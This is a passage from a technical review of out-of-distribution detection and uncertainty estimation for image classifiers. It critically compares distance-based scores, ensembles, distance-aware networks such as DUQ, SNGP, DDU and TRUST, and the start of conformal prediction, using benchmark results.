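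The size of the error term does not match the results either. With $k=20$ and $n=50{,}000$, $(k/n)^{1/d}$ is 0.98 for 342 features and 0.91 for 85, so the term would fall by just 7% even if the distance used only the selected quarter of the features. In the theorem, $d$ is also the number of features, but Gao and colleagues proved that nearest-neighbour distances depend on intrinsic dimension. For data that vary in ten directions, the term would be 0.46.

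The paper's introductory illustration has the same weakness. If 50,000 points evenly fill a cube with 2,048 dimensions, a smaller cube containing ten of them must have sides 0.9958 times as long, so this neighbourhood covers nearly the whole range of every feature. In ten dimensions, the sides would be 0.43 times as long. But learned features are neither uniform nor independent, and they cluster by class.

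Ghosal and colleagues also compared three masks that each kept a quarter of the features during training, to separate the effect of how many features are kept from the effect of which ones. FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 31.3% with the most relevant features, 42.2% with random ones and 64.0% with the least relevant. The random mask had a lower FPR95 than ordinary nearest neighbours (47.2%) but a marginally worse AUROC, so using fewer features brought no clear benefit by itself. Even masks that kept three quarters of the features beat the ordinary method.

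The new training rule also improved the calibration of the softmax confidence, which involves no distance to the training data. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, it reduced the expected calibration error from 15.1% to 5.8%. The comparison in the table also used different numbers of neighbours, 20 for the new method and 200 for the old one on CIFAR-100.

A cleaner test would keep the network fixed and reduce the dimension afterwards. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) did this with principal component analysis. On convolutional networks, projecting all features onto one shared subspace improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons, but it still did not rank among the leading scores. On vision transformers, a newer type of network, the largest gains came from using a separate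 subspace for each predicted class. Removing directions can therefore help, but the size of the gain depends on which directions are removed. This is more consistent with irrelevant features diluting a signal than with distances generally failing at high $d$.

### Images close to the known classes

Unfamiliar images that resemble a known class are much harder to detect than distant ones, partly for geometric reasons. In the earlier example with 1,000 independent features, the distance to the centre detected a shift of length 5 with an AUROC of only 0.65. For a shift of length 15, the AUROC is above 0.999, because tripling the shift adds nine times as much to the squared distance, while the ordinary variation hardly changes.

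The network may also never have learned the features that distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network could tell cats from vehicles without learning the details that distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two animals overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537.

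Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built an especially hard test from ImageNet's own labelling errors. They collected 655 validation images that show none of the 1,000 classes, such as a freshwater fish labelled "electric ray". Human labellers had once accepted each image as a member of a known class, so close resemblance is built in. For the most accurate of their ordinary classifiers, they report the best of 21 scores on each collection:

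| Unfamiliar images | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO (checked by hand for familiar objects) | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD (also checked) | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures are optimistic, since nobody can choose the best score for unfamiliar images before seeing them. The best FPR95 that any of the eight classifiers achieved on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 64.4%. The network, training data and familiar images are the same in every row, so the number of features cannot explain why FPR95 ranges from 1% to 65%.

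Some apparent failures on close inputs come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examined a test on scanned documents that used memos as the unfamiliar class, although the network had trained on memos and the detector's reference data contained them. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.56 and the nearest-neighbour score 0.63, because the distances correctly placed the memos among the familiar documents. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROCs rose to 0.94 and 0.92.

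### Distance scores in 2025 and 2026

The original Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores now serve mainly as baselines. Müller and Hein found that the Mahalanobis score worked well for some networks and badly for others of similar accuracy. They traced much of the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If the features followed the normal distributions that the score assumes, concentration would make these lengths nearly constant within a class at $d=1024$. In the networks where the score did badly, the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes.

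In one such network, images with long feature vectors got large Mahalanobis distances whether or not they were familiar, and unfamiliar images with short feature vectors passed as familiar. Single-coloured images were often mistaken for familiar ones for this reason, because they activate a network only weakly. The score failed because the lengths were less concentrated than they would be under the model used to compute it, whereas the usual complaint about high-dimensional data is that distances are too concentrated.

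The remedy, Mahalanobis++, scales each feature vector to length 1 before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. Müller and Hein tested it on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five collections of unfamiliar images:

| Score | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 38.9% |
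| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |

Mahalanobis++ was the best score on 30 of the 44 networks tested. It made little difference, or slightly worsened results, where the feature lengths were already well behaved. It also doesn't always beat nearest neighbours. Ghosal and colleagues had already normalised the features for their Mahalanobis baseline, which had an FPR95 of 56.9% on CIFAR-100, against 47.2% for nearest neighbours.

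Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, improved on Mahalanobis++ for 16 of 17 networks with a score that has nothing to tune. From the normalised features they compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $d_c(x)$ to every class centre, and then

$$S(x)=\log\frac{\min_c\, d_c(x)}{\operatorname{Var}_c\, d_c(x)}$$

A high score again means that the image is unfamiliar. A familiar image tends to be much closer to some classes than to others, so the variance of its class distances is large, while an unfamiliar image is more nearly equally far from all classes. Low contrast between the distances therefore raises the score and helps identify unfamiliar images.

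Distance scores also did well on Fi-ImageNet-1k, where Mahalanobis++ or its relative version had the lowest FPR95 for six of the eight classifiers, though the lead over the next best score was small. A larger comparison, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), suggests that no score is best in general. It tested 21 scores, not including Mahalanobis++, on 56 networks with the same architecture and training set but different training methods. The pairing of score and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. Several leading scores were at or near their best on the standard network, which their designers had probably used to develop them.

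Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found a similar dependence on scale. With smaller images, Mahalanobis++ beat the original Mahalanobis score in 93% of comparisons on one convolutional network, but was rarely among the top scores. On ImageNet, it ranked first more often than any of the other 21 scores they tested.

### The wrong-question objection

Li and colleagues argue that no refinement of these scores can solve the problem. A distance score measures whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, and a margin score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different source. A classifier of cats and dogs can confidently label an airplane "cat" if it has the features that separate cats from dogs. Conversely, a familiar photograph that shows objects from two known classes makes the classifier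 unsure of the label. Margin scores separated such ImageNet photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

To measure how far distance scores fall short of what the features allow, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that separates familiar from unfamiliar features using examples of both. They treat the oracle's remaining error as irreducible because the features of the two groups overlap. Much of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle came from irrelevant directions. When they computed principal components from both groups and kept the number that worked best, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the 32 components that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on plants and animals, so choosing the right components requires knowing in advance which kind of unfamiliar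 images will appear.

Even a perfect description of the familiar data would not be enough to rank points as well as possible. In a one-dimensional example from the paper, familiar points have mean 0, unfamiliar points have mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. The density of the familiar data is the same at −2 and 2, although a point at 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Ranking points by this density gives an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the ratio of the two densities, which can only be computed with knowledge of the unfamiliar data.

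Li and colleagues considered several remedies:

- Training the network to be uncertain on sample outliers improved detection in most of their tests, but cost over 10% in accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions.
- An extra class for "anything else", trained on cups and skyscrapers, caught bottles and cans but missed hamsters and mice, which looked more like the known class "porcupine".
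- Larger networks helped slowly. The largest still had an oracle error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD.
- Bayesian methods and ensembles measure uncertainty about the network's weights. This shrinks as familiar training data accumulate, but unfamiliar images do not become any rarer.

The oracle is a less certain yardstick than it looks. It is linear, so it cannot separate unfamiliar features that have the same mean as the familiar ones but a wider spread, which a distance score can do. It also trains and tests on the same unfamiliar collection. Lee and Kang show how much that can matter. They fitted linear detectors to network features and tested them on new images, either from a collection used in the fitting or from one left out of it:

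| Familiar images | AUROC, same collection | AUROC, new collection | AUROC, Lee and Kang's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

Most of the detectors' apparent advantage came from recognising a particular collection. On CIFAR-100, a detector trained on other unfamiliar images did worse on a new collection than a distance score that used none. Lee and Kang did not test the oracle of Li and colleagues, but it is the same kind of detector, so its lead probably overstates how well a general detector could do. The result also supports the claim that the useful directions differ between collections.

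Balachandran, one of the few to respond directly to the two critiques, calls them complementary. Testers can correct a leaked class, but the limit that Li and colleagues describe remains even on a clean benchmark.

An experiment by Rozumnyi and colleagues suggests that, at least for some models, the main obstacle is missing information about what the unfamiliar objects might be. They used networks that compare images with written class names, and added names of absent classes so that an image could match one of those instead. The best FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k was about 51% with names proposed by a language model, but 6% with the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, so the features did contain the necessary information.

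The objection rules out a guarantee that the scores will work on arbitrary unfamiliar inputs. The scores can still be useful, because a measure of something other than unfamiliarity can be a good proxy for it, as the 1.2% for plants shows. The objection does not depend on distance concentration, because a network that has not learned to tell cats from dogs would confuse them even with only two features.

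### Unfamiliar images and wrong predictions

A score can be good at finding unfamiliar images but poor at finding errors. Krumpl and colleagues measured both abilities for their 56 networks. Their table includes softmax confidence, nearest neighbours and GRAM, a score based on statistics of the activations in many layers.

| AUROC for separating | Softmax confidence | Nearest neighbours | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
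| correct from wrong predictions on familiar images | 0.848 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| correctly labelled familiar images from unfamiliar ones | 0.907 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| wrongly labelled familiar images from unfamiliar ones | 0.677 | 0.840 | 0.897 |

GRAM is good at detecting unfamiliar images but no better than chance at finding errors on familiar ones. This behaviour scores well on the usual benchmark, which counts a misclassified familiar image as one to accept. Nearest neighbours had an overall AUROC of 0.879 for unfamiliar images. The last two rows imply an AUROC of about 0.85 for softmax confidence at a typical accuracy of 76%, so nearest neighbours would score higher on the benchmark.

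An operator who wants to accept only correct predictions would instead choose softmax confidence. For this operator, a failure is either a wrong prediction on a familiar image or any prediction on an unfamiliar one. The failure AUROC is the average of the first two rows, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Softmax confidence scores higher in both rows, so its failure AUROC is higher for any mixture. If half the failures are unfamiliar images, its failure AUROC is 0.88, compared with 0.76 for nearest neighbours.

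Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoided the conflict by comparing unfamiliar images only with correctly classified familiar ones and testing error detection separately. Scores based on class probabilities found errors best on both types of network. Scores based on the geometry of the features became competitive on convolutional networks as the unfamiliar images became less similar to the familiar ones.

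The distinction matters even more under input drift. In the benchmarks, every prediction on an unfamiliar image is wrong. Photographs from a new camera or hospital may have distance scores that are just as unusual, but the classifier can still label most of them correctly. Li and colleagues point out that designers build networks to tolerate such changes. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 drifted images correctly, and a detector rejects 95% of both the correctly and incorrectly labeled images as unfamiliar. The detector prevents 95 errors but discards 855 correct predictions.

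## Tests of ensembles and distance-aware networks on shifted data

Testing whether a classifier's confidence changes with its accuracy requires inputs that have shifted but still have a correct label. Researchers usually make them by corrupting familiar test images in graded steps. Images from classes absent from the training data don't work for this test, because every prediction on them is wrong.

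### Graded corruption

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of this kind. They applied 16 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images at five levels of intensity, producing 80 corrupted copies of each test set. A blurred photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog", so the design simulates input drift with known labels.

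Accuracy falls as the images become more damaged, and confidence should fall with it. Suppose accuracy drops from 92% to 60% while average confidence drops only from 93% to 85%. Then the classifier would be badly overconfident on the damaged images, even though it was well calibrated on the originals.

Besides images, Ovadia and colleagues used records of clicks on online advertisements. They replaced the values of categorical features at random, with increasing probability, to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time. None of these tests covers real drift, because the labels never change.

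### Temperature scaling, dropout and ensembles

Engineers fit the temperature-scaling constant $T$ on undamaged validation images. In a two-class problem with $T=2$, a score gap of 4 becomes 2, and the confidence falls from 98% to 88%. That may match the accuracy on undamaged images. But if heavy noise cuts accuracy to 60% and the typical score gap stays at 4, the confidence is still 88%.

Monte Carlo dropout runs an input through one network many times, setting a random share of the activations to zero each time, and averages the softmax outputs. A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Training pushes these networks toward similar outputs on familiar inputs but does little to keep their outputs similar elsewhere.

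Suppose three networks give the following probabilities for class A in a two-class problem:

| Input | Three networks | Average | Entropy of the average (bits) | Part due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Ambiguous | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Disputed | 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

The last column is the entropy of the average minus the average of the three entropies. The ambiguous input and the disputed input have the same average, so both get the lowest possible confidence. Only the disputed input is worth sending to an expert, because the networks would learn something from its label. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data could remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is the kind that comes from ambiguous data.

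An ensemble cannot detect a mistake that all its members share. If the three networks assign the probabilities in the first row to a wrong label, the input still looks easy to classify.

### Calibration as corruption grows

Ovadia and colleagues report each method's expected calibration error across the corrupted copies. The upper quartile is the error that the worst quarter of the copies exceed.

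| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

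Every method got worse as the damage increased. On images, temperature scaling and dropout did about as well as the ensemble under light damage, but the ensemble did better under heavy damage. Five networks were enough to get most of the ensemble's gain. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals, so the ensemble's advantage does not come simply from its size.

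On the advertising data, by contrast, temperature scaling made calibration worse than no correction, and the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network. The ensemble still had a better Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities), which also depends on how well a model separates likely clicks from unlikely ones. This comparison, which people often cite as proof that ensembles stay calibrated under drift, does not show that for tabular data.

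Later work tried to fix temperature scaling. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) estimates how far new images have shifted by comparing the network's outputs on them with its outputs on familiar images under known corruptions. The method uses no labels for the new images, so it cannot detect real drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (October 2026) used the same design to test a new training method on corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, and found lower calibration error than most rival methods at every level of corruption. Rabanser and Papernot's 2025 experiments showed that ensembles are still useful for ranking errors.

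### Feature collapse

A network's features can lose the information that a distance score depends on. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, call this feature collapse. Their example has two standard normal features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label that depends only on the sign of $x_1$. The best classifier ignores $x_2$, so a network may learn to compute only $x_1$. It then maps the typical input (1, 0) and the extreme outlier (1, 1000) to the same point, and no nearest-neighbour search or density estimate on these features can separate them.

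Whether the network should separate them depends on what $x_2$ is. A value of 1,000 is alarming if both features are medical measurements, but the network should ignore $x_2$ if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The training labels don't determine which case applies.

Collapse is the opposite of the dilution that irrelevant features cause, but both problems can occur in the same network, for different features.

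### Limits on stretching and squashing

Three methods try to prevent collapse by controlling how a network changes distances. Let $h(x)$ be the features that the network computes for input $x$. The aim is

$$L_1\,\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|h(x)-h(x')\|\;\le\;L_2\,\|x-x'\|$$

for all pairs of inputs, with $L_1$ above zero. The lower limit stops the network from squashing different inputs together. The upper limit stops it from stretching trivial differences into large ones.

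Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), a method by van Amersfoort and colleagues, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows when the sum of the network's class outputs changes too fast or too slowly as the input changes. In a two-dimensional test, penalizing only fast changes left regions of high confidence far from the data, and penalizing slow changes as well removed them. But the sum is a single number, so its gradient is a single direction, and the researchers acknowledge that the penalty has no effect in directions perpendicular to the gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so there are 3,071 such directions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why the penalty works speculative.

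The other two methods are the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU). Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced SNGP in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, and Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) introduced DDU in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. Both use residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. Spectral normalisation rescales the layer's weights so that $g$ multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most a constant $c$. If $c$ is below 1, then by the triangle inequality the distance between the layer's two outputs is between $1-c$ and $1+c$ times the distance between the inputs.

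The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c=0.5$, ten layers may shrink a distance to a thousandth of its size or stretch it 58-fold. In practice $c$ is often above 1, which removes the lower limit. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tuned these methods on validation data in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* and arrived at $c$ values of 6 and 7.

The lower limit also cannot hold for all images if the network has fewer features than the image has pixel values, because any continuous function from 3,072 numbers to 512 gives some different inputs the same output. Liu and colleagues need the limit to hold only for realistic data and a meaningful distance, and they point out that large reductions in dimension can roughly preserve distances. This is plausible for familiar images with a low intrinsic dimension, but less certain for unfamiliar ones, which may not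 vary in the same few directions.

*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces DUQ's penalty with a network whose construction fixes both limits on its sensitivity.

### From features to a confidence score

DUQ learns a centre $e_c$ for each class and drops the softmax. Its output for class $c$ is

$$K_c=\exp\left(-\frac{\tfrac1n\|W_c h(x)-e_c\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

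where $W_c$ is a learned matrix, $n$ is the length of the centre and $\sigma$ sets the scale. The class with the largest $K_c$ wins, and that value is the confidence. With the usual $\sigma=0.1$, an average squared difference of 0.01 per number gives a confidence of 0.61, and one of 0.1 gives 0.007. All the outputs can be close to zero at once, which softmax fractions cannot. Mukhoti and colleagues point out a drawback. An ambiguous digit halfway between two centres is far from both, so DUQ cannot distinguish it from an unfamiliar input.

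SNGP keeps the softmax but replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which treats the class scores as uncertain. The variance $v$ of the scores depends on the similarity, $e^{-\|h-h'\|^2/2}$, between the input's features $h$ and the features $h'$ of the training examples. This variance is small near the training data and approaches 1 far away. The usual implementation divides the class scores by $\sqrt{1+\eta v}$, where $\eta$ is a constant, so confidence depends on both the gap between the scores and the distance from the training data. With $\eta=30$, the value that Postels and colleagues used, a two-class score gap of 4 gives a confidence of 97% at $v=0.01$ and 67% at $v=1$.

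DDU trains an ordinary softmax network with spectral normalisation. It then fits one normal distribution per class to the features and computes the density of a new input's features under the mixture. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, it gives each class its own covariance. The density is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, and the softmax entropy is meant to detect ambiguous ones.

Liu and colleagues justify distance awareness with a worst-case argument. Let $q$ be the probability that an input comes from the familiar domain. If the labels outside that domain may be as unfavourable as possible, the best prediction is $q$ times the classifier's probability plus $1-q$ times a uniform distribution over the classes. With ten classes, $q=0.5$ and a classifier probability of 0.98, this gives 0.54. Input drift is rarely that unfavourable, and if the classifier still labels 90% of such inputs correctly,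 0.54 is far too low.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

All three methods did well on the task they were designed for. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUQ on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers as unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was 0.861 without the penalty and 0.927 with it, compared with 0.906 for a softmax network, but the penalty lowered accuracy by one percentage point. With clothing images as the training data and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar images, the penalty made little difference.

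Mukhoti and colleagues compared all the methods on a larger network, again with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data:

| Method | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.977 | 0.921 |

DDU performed as well as an ensemble while using a single network. In a network without residual connections or spectral normalisation, the same density score reached only 0.517 on a hard ImageNet test, barely above chance, while an ensemble of three reached 0.566. This supports the claim that the features matter more than the method of measuring distance, although the two kinds of network also differ in other ways.

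Separating density from ambiguity also helped in choosing which images to label. Mukhoti and colleagues filled a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one and let each method pick images from it. With 240 labelled images, DDU's classifier was 70% accurate. The classifier trained on images picked by softmax entropy never got above about 50%, because that method kept choosing ambiguous digits.

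Mukhoti and colleagues also used corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but only to measure how well each score separates them from uncorrupted ones. The test counts a slightly blurred image as one to flag even if the network still labels it correctly, so it does not measure how well a score identifies the network's errors.

### Ranking errors on shifted images

Postels and colleagues ran the missing test by measuring failure AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images at all levels of corruption, including none. They also tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, on corrupted photographs and on simulated drives in which the sun sets and the rain gets heavier.

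| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Street photographs | Simulated drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

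DDU's density ranked errors worse than plain softmax entropy in every column. On the simulated drives, wrong pixels had slightly higher densities than correct ones. Postels and colleagues attribute this to the features, which contain much information that is irrelevant to whether the label is right but still affects the density. SNGP, the one distance-aware method that did well, derives its uncertainty from its class predictions. Nearest-neighbour distances had the same weakness as DDU's density on unshifted images.

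In the table from Postels and colleagues, SNGP beats softmax entropy in three columns and ties with it in the fourth, the simulated drives, although they say it wins consistently. The drives are the closest of the four to real drift, and no method beat softmax entropy by more than 0.01 on them. The large advantages of dropout and ensembles come from the artificial corruptions. At the lowest sun angles in the drives, however, all the networks tended to label the sky "building", and the softmax network was the most confident in this error.

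The results for DUQ and DDU are less certain than they look because Postels and colleagues chose each method's settings by validation loss. For DUQ on CIFAR-10 they list a penalty of zero, so the test may have examined DUQ without its protection against collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had warned against using accuracy to choose the penalty, because the penalty can reduce accuracy. They tuned it by how well confidence separated right from wrong predictions on validation data.

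The reimplemented DDU detected unfamiliar images far less well than the original. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its AUROC was 0.663 on house numbers and 0.638 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.979 and 0.913 in Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments. The networks differed, but a gap this large suggests that the reimplementation's features were poorly suited to detecting unfamiliar images. Poor features may also explain some of DDU's failure to rank errors.

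DDU's design also partly addresses the criticism. Mukhoti and colleagues recommend first rejecting low-density inputs, then using softmax entropy on the rest. Postels and colleagues tested only the density. Neither paper shows whether the two steps together rank errors under drift better than softmax entropy alone.

Assessments of DUQ and DDU in 2026 are mixed. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, credits them with high-quality estimates of epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, repeats the warning that their reliability depends on architecture and training. *probly* (2026), a new software library, offers both methods and implements DUQ with a penalty weight of 0.5, the value that van Amersfoort and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

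### TRUST

Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *TRUST*, argue from high-dimensional geometry that a distance should be a better confidence score than anything computed from the network's outputs. In high dimensions, random points with independent features lie near the surface of a sphere, and any two of them are nearly perpendicular as seen from its centre. They conclude that training data form small, well-separated clusters in a network's feature space, so the angle between an input and its nearest cluster should measure uncertainty.

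The theorem's estimate of the smallest cosine between any two of $n$ random points on a sphere is about $-\sqrt{2\ln n/d}$. The proof loses a factor of $\sqrt2$ because there are about $n^2/2$ pairs. For 50,000 points and 512 features, the formula gives −0.21, but the correct value is about −0.27. The smallest cosine still tends to zero as $d$ grows.

The weak step in the argument is applying a theorem about random points to learned features. The theorem assumes that points are independent and spread evenly over the whole sphere, so they form no clusters. Learned features are neither independent nor evenly spread. ReLU features also cannot be negative, which alone can rule out right angles. For example, two points whose features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 have a cosine close to 0.75 in high dimensions, an angle of about 41°.

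A second theorem holds that noise affects the cosine of a small angle less than it affects an ordinary score. For angles of 5° and 6° with a random error of 1°, the noise in the cosine is about 0.0017, but so is the difference between the two cosines. The cosines are therefore as likely to be put in the wrong order as the angles themselves.

The method does not use the training data. It searches for a small change to the input that makes the network fully confident in the label it has already chosen. The score is the cosine between the features before and after the change. Harikumar and Rana treat the changed input as the centre of the nearest cluster, but the procedure does not ensure that it is near any training example. If the network is already almost certain, the change is tiny and the score is close to 1. The score should therefore resemble softmax confidence, so the two need to be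 compared directly.

Their CIFAR-10 results include no such comparison for the ordinary network, trained with the usual cross-entropy loss:

| Training and score | Accuracy | Area under risk-coverage curve | Excess over the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, TRUST | 92.1% | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| Ordinary, SIRC (four versions) | 92.1% | 0.076 to 0.083 | 0.073 to 0.079 |
| LogitNorm, its own confidence | 94.4% | 0.009 | 0.007 |
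| LogitNorm, TRUST | 94.4% | 0.006 | 0.005 |

LogitNorm is a training method that limits the size of the class scores. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which use the same network, and TRUST clearly improves the ranking there. On the ordinary network, TRUST did no better than LogitNorm without TRUST.

The SIRC rows cannot be an accurate measure of the method. SIRC combines softmax confidence, which normally ranks errors on CIFAR-10 very well, with a second score. Yet these results are no better than chance, since a random ranking would have an area equal to the error rate, 0.079. The experiment most likely ran SIRC incorrectly.

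The most relevant result for drift comes from tissue slides. The network trained on slides from three hospitals and was 83.5% accurate on slides from a new one. Among the fifth of the images with the highest TRUST scores, accuracy was 93.5%. The corresponding figure for Monte Carlo dropout was 87.0%, on a slightly more accurate network. The slides do come from a different source, and the gain is real, but the comparison again omits softmax confidence. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Harikumar and Rana show that accuracy rises steadily as they keep only images with higher TRUST scores, but they do not compare TRUST with another method. They used only selected classes from the two ImageNet-based data sets, such as 100 on which the network was 80% to 90% accurate.

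### Computing cost

Postels and colleagues timed most of the methods on one graphics processor with small images. The ensemble row multiplies their softmax figures by five.

| Method | Training, per image | Prediction, per image |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.14 ms | 0.36 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 runs | 1.13 ms | 5.17 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | about 5.7 ms | about 1.8 ms |
| DUQ | 3.68 ms | 0.35 ms |
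| SNGP | 2.47 ms | 0.44 ms |
| DDU | 2.26 ms | 0.49 ms |
| TRUST | no extra training | several seconds |

Temperature scaling adds only a quick fit on validation data. The distance-aware methods save time over ensembles mainly at prediction. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' own timing, a pass through the training data took 103 seconds for DUQ and 105 for an ensemble of five, so DUQ saved almost no training time.

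TRUST is thousands of times slower than the other methods because it optimises each input separately, for 10,000 steps in the main experiments. Most of those steps may be unnecessary. When Harikumar and Rana stopped after ten, accuracy on the best-scoring 80% of CIFAR-10 images was 98.0%, compared with 98.2% after the full run.

### Dimension as a possible cause

Postels and colleagues varied the strength of the regularisation that limits stretching and squashing, and tested digit classifiers on rotated digits. Stronger regularisation did not reliably improve the ranking of errors, and for DUQ it went with a worse ranking (a correlation of −0.83). They suggest this is because the regularisation relies on Euclidean distance, which they consider meaningless for high-dimensional data such as images. They did not test this explanation by changing the number of pixels or features. Irrelevant variation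 would explain the result equally well, since rotating a digit moves it a long way in pixel space but often leaves its label clear.

Their comparison of methods also gives little support to the idea. SNGP and DDU used the same type of network with the same spectral normalisation, and both measured distances in feature space. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, SNGP had a failure AUROC of 0.833 and DDU had 0.673. The number of pixels was the same for both, so it cannot account for the difference. The difference fits better with SNGP's use of class scores.

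Ensembles had more trouble with low-dimensional data than with images. On a two-dimensional problem with two crescent-shaped classes, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that all the networks in an ensemble learned nearly the same boundary, so the ensemble stayed confident far from the data. They attribute this to the problem's simplicity and low dimension, which left little room for the networks' predictions to differ. An ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 was slightly better than DUQ, their distance-aware network, at detecting images of house numbers as unfamiliar.

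Harikumar and Rana's argument depends most directly on dimension, but they compared five networks without varying the number of features within any of them. They report that TRUST works less well on smaller networks. Accuracy was also lower on those networks, at 74% for the smallest convolutional network and 92% for the main one, so either dimension or better features could explain the difference. A better controlled experiment would add uninformative features to the same data in steps, as Houle and colleagues did for clusters, and measure failure AUROC at each level of corruption.

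## Conformal prediction when the data drift

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, adds a guarantee about how often the classifier will be wrong to any score, including those compared so far, which have none. It replaces the single predicted label with a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This probability is the label coverage, not to be confused with the coverage of a classifier that abstains, which is the share of predictions it accepts. The guarantee holds for any classifier and any number of features, but not under drift.

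### P-values from ranks

The method starts from a nonconformity score, a number that measures how unusual a label would be for an input. It can be 1 minus the label's softmax probability, for example, or the distance from the input to the centre of the label's class. The method also needs a calibration set of $n$ labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. Their scores, computed with the true labels, are $s_1,\dots,s_n$. If a candidate label for a new input has score $s$, its p-value is

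$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}$$

If four of the 99 calibration scores are at least as high as $s$, the p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. The prediction set contains every label whose p-value exceeds the target error rate $\alpha$. For $\alpha=0.1$, it contains the labels with scores no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. Suppose that score is 0.7 and the softmax probabilities of three labels are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. Their nonconformity scores are 0.45, 0.65 and 0.90, so the set contains the first two labels.

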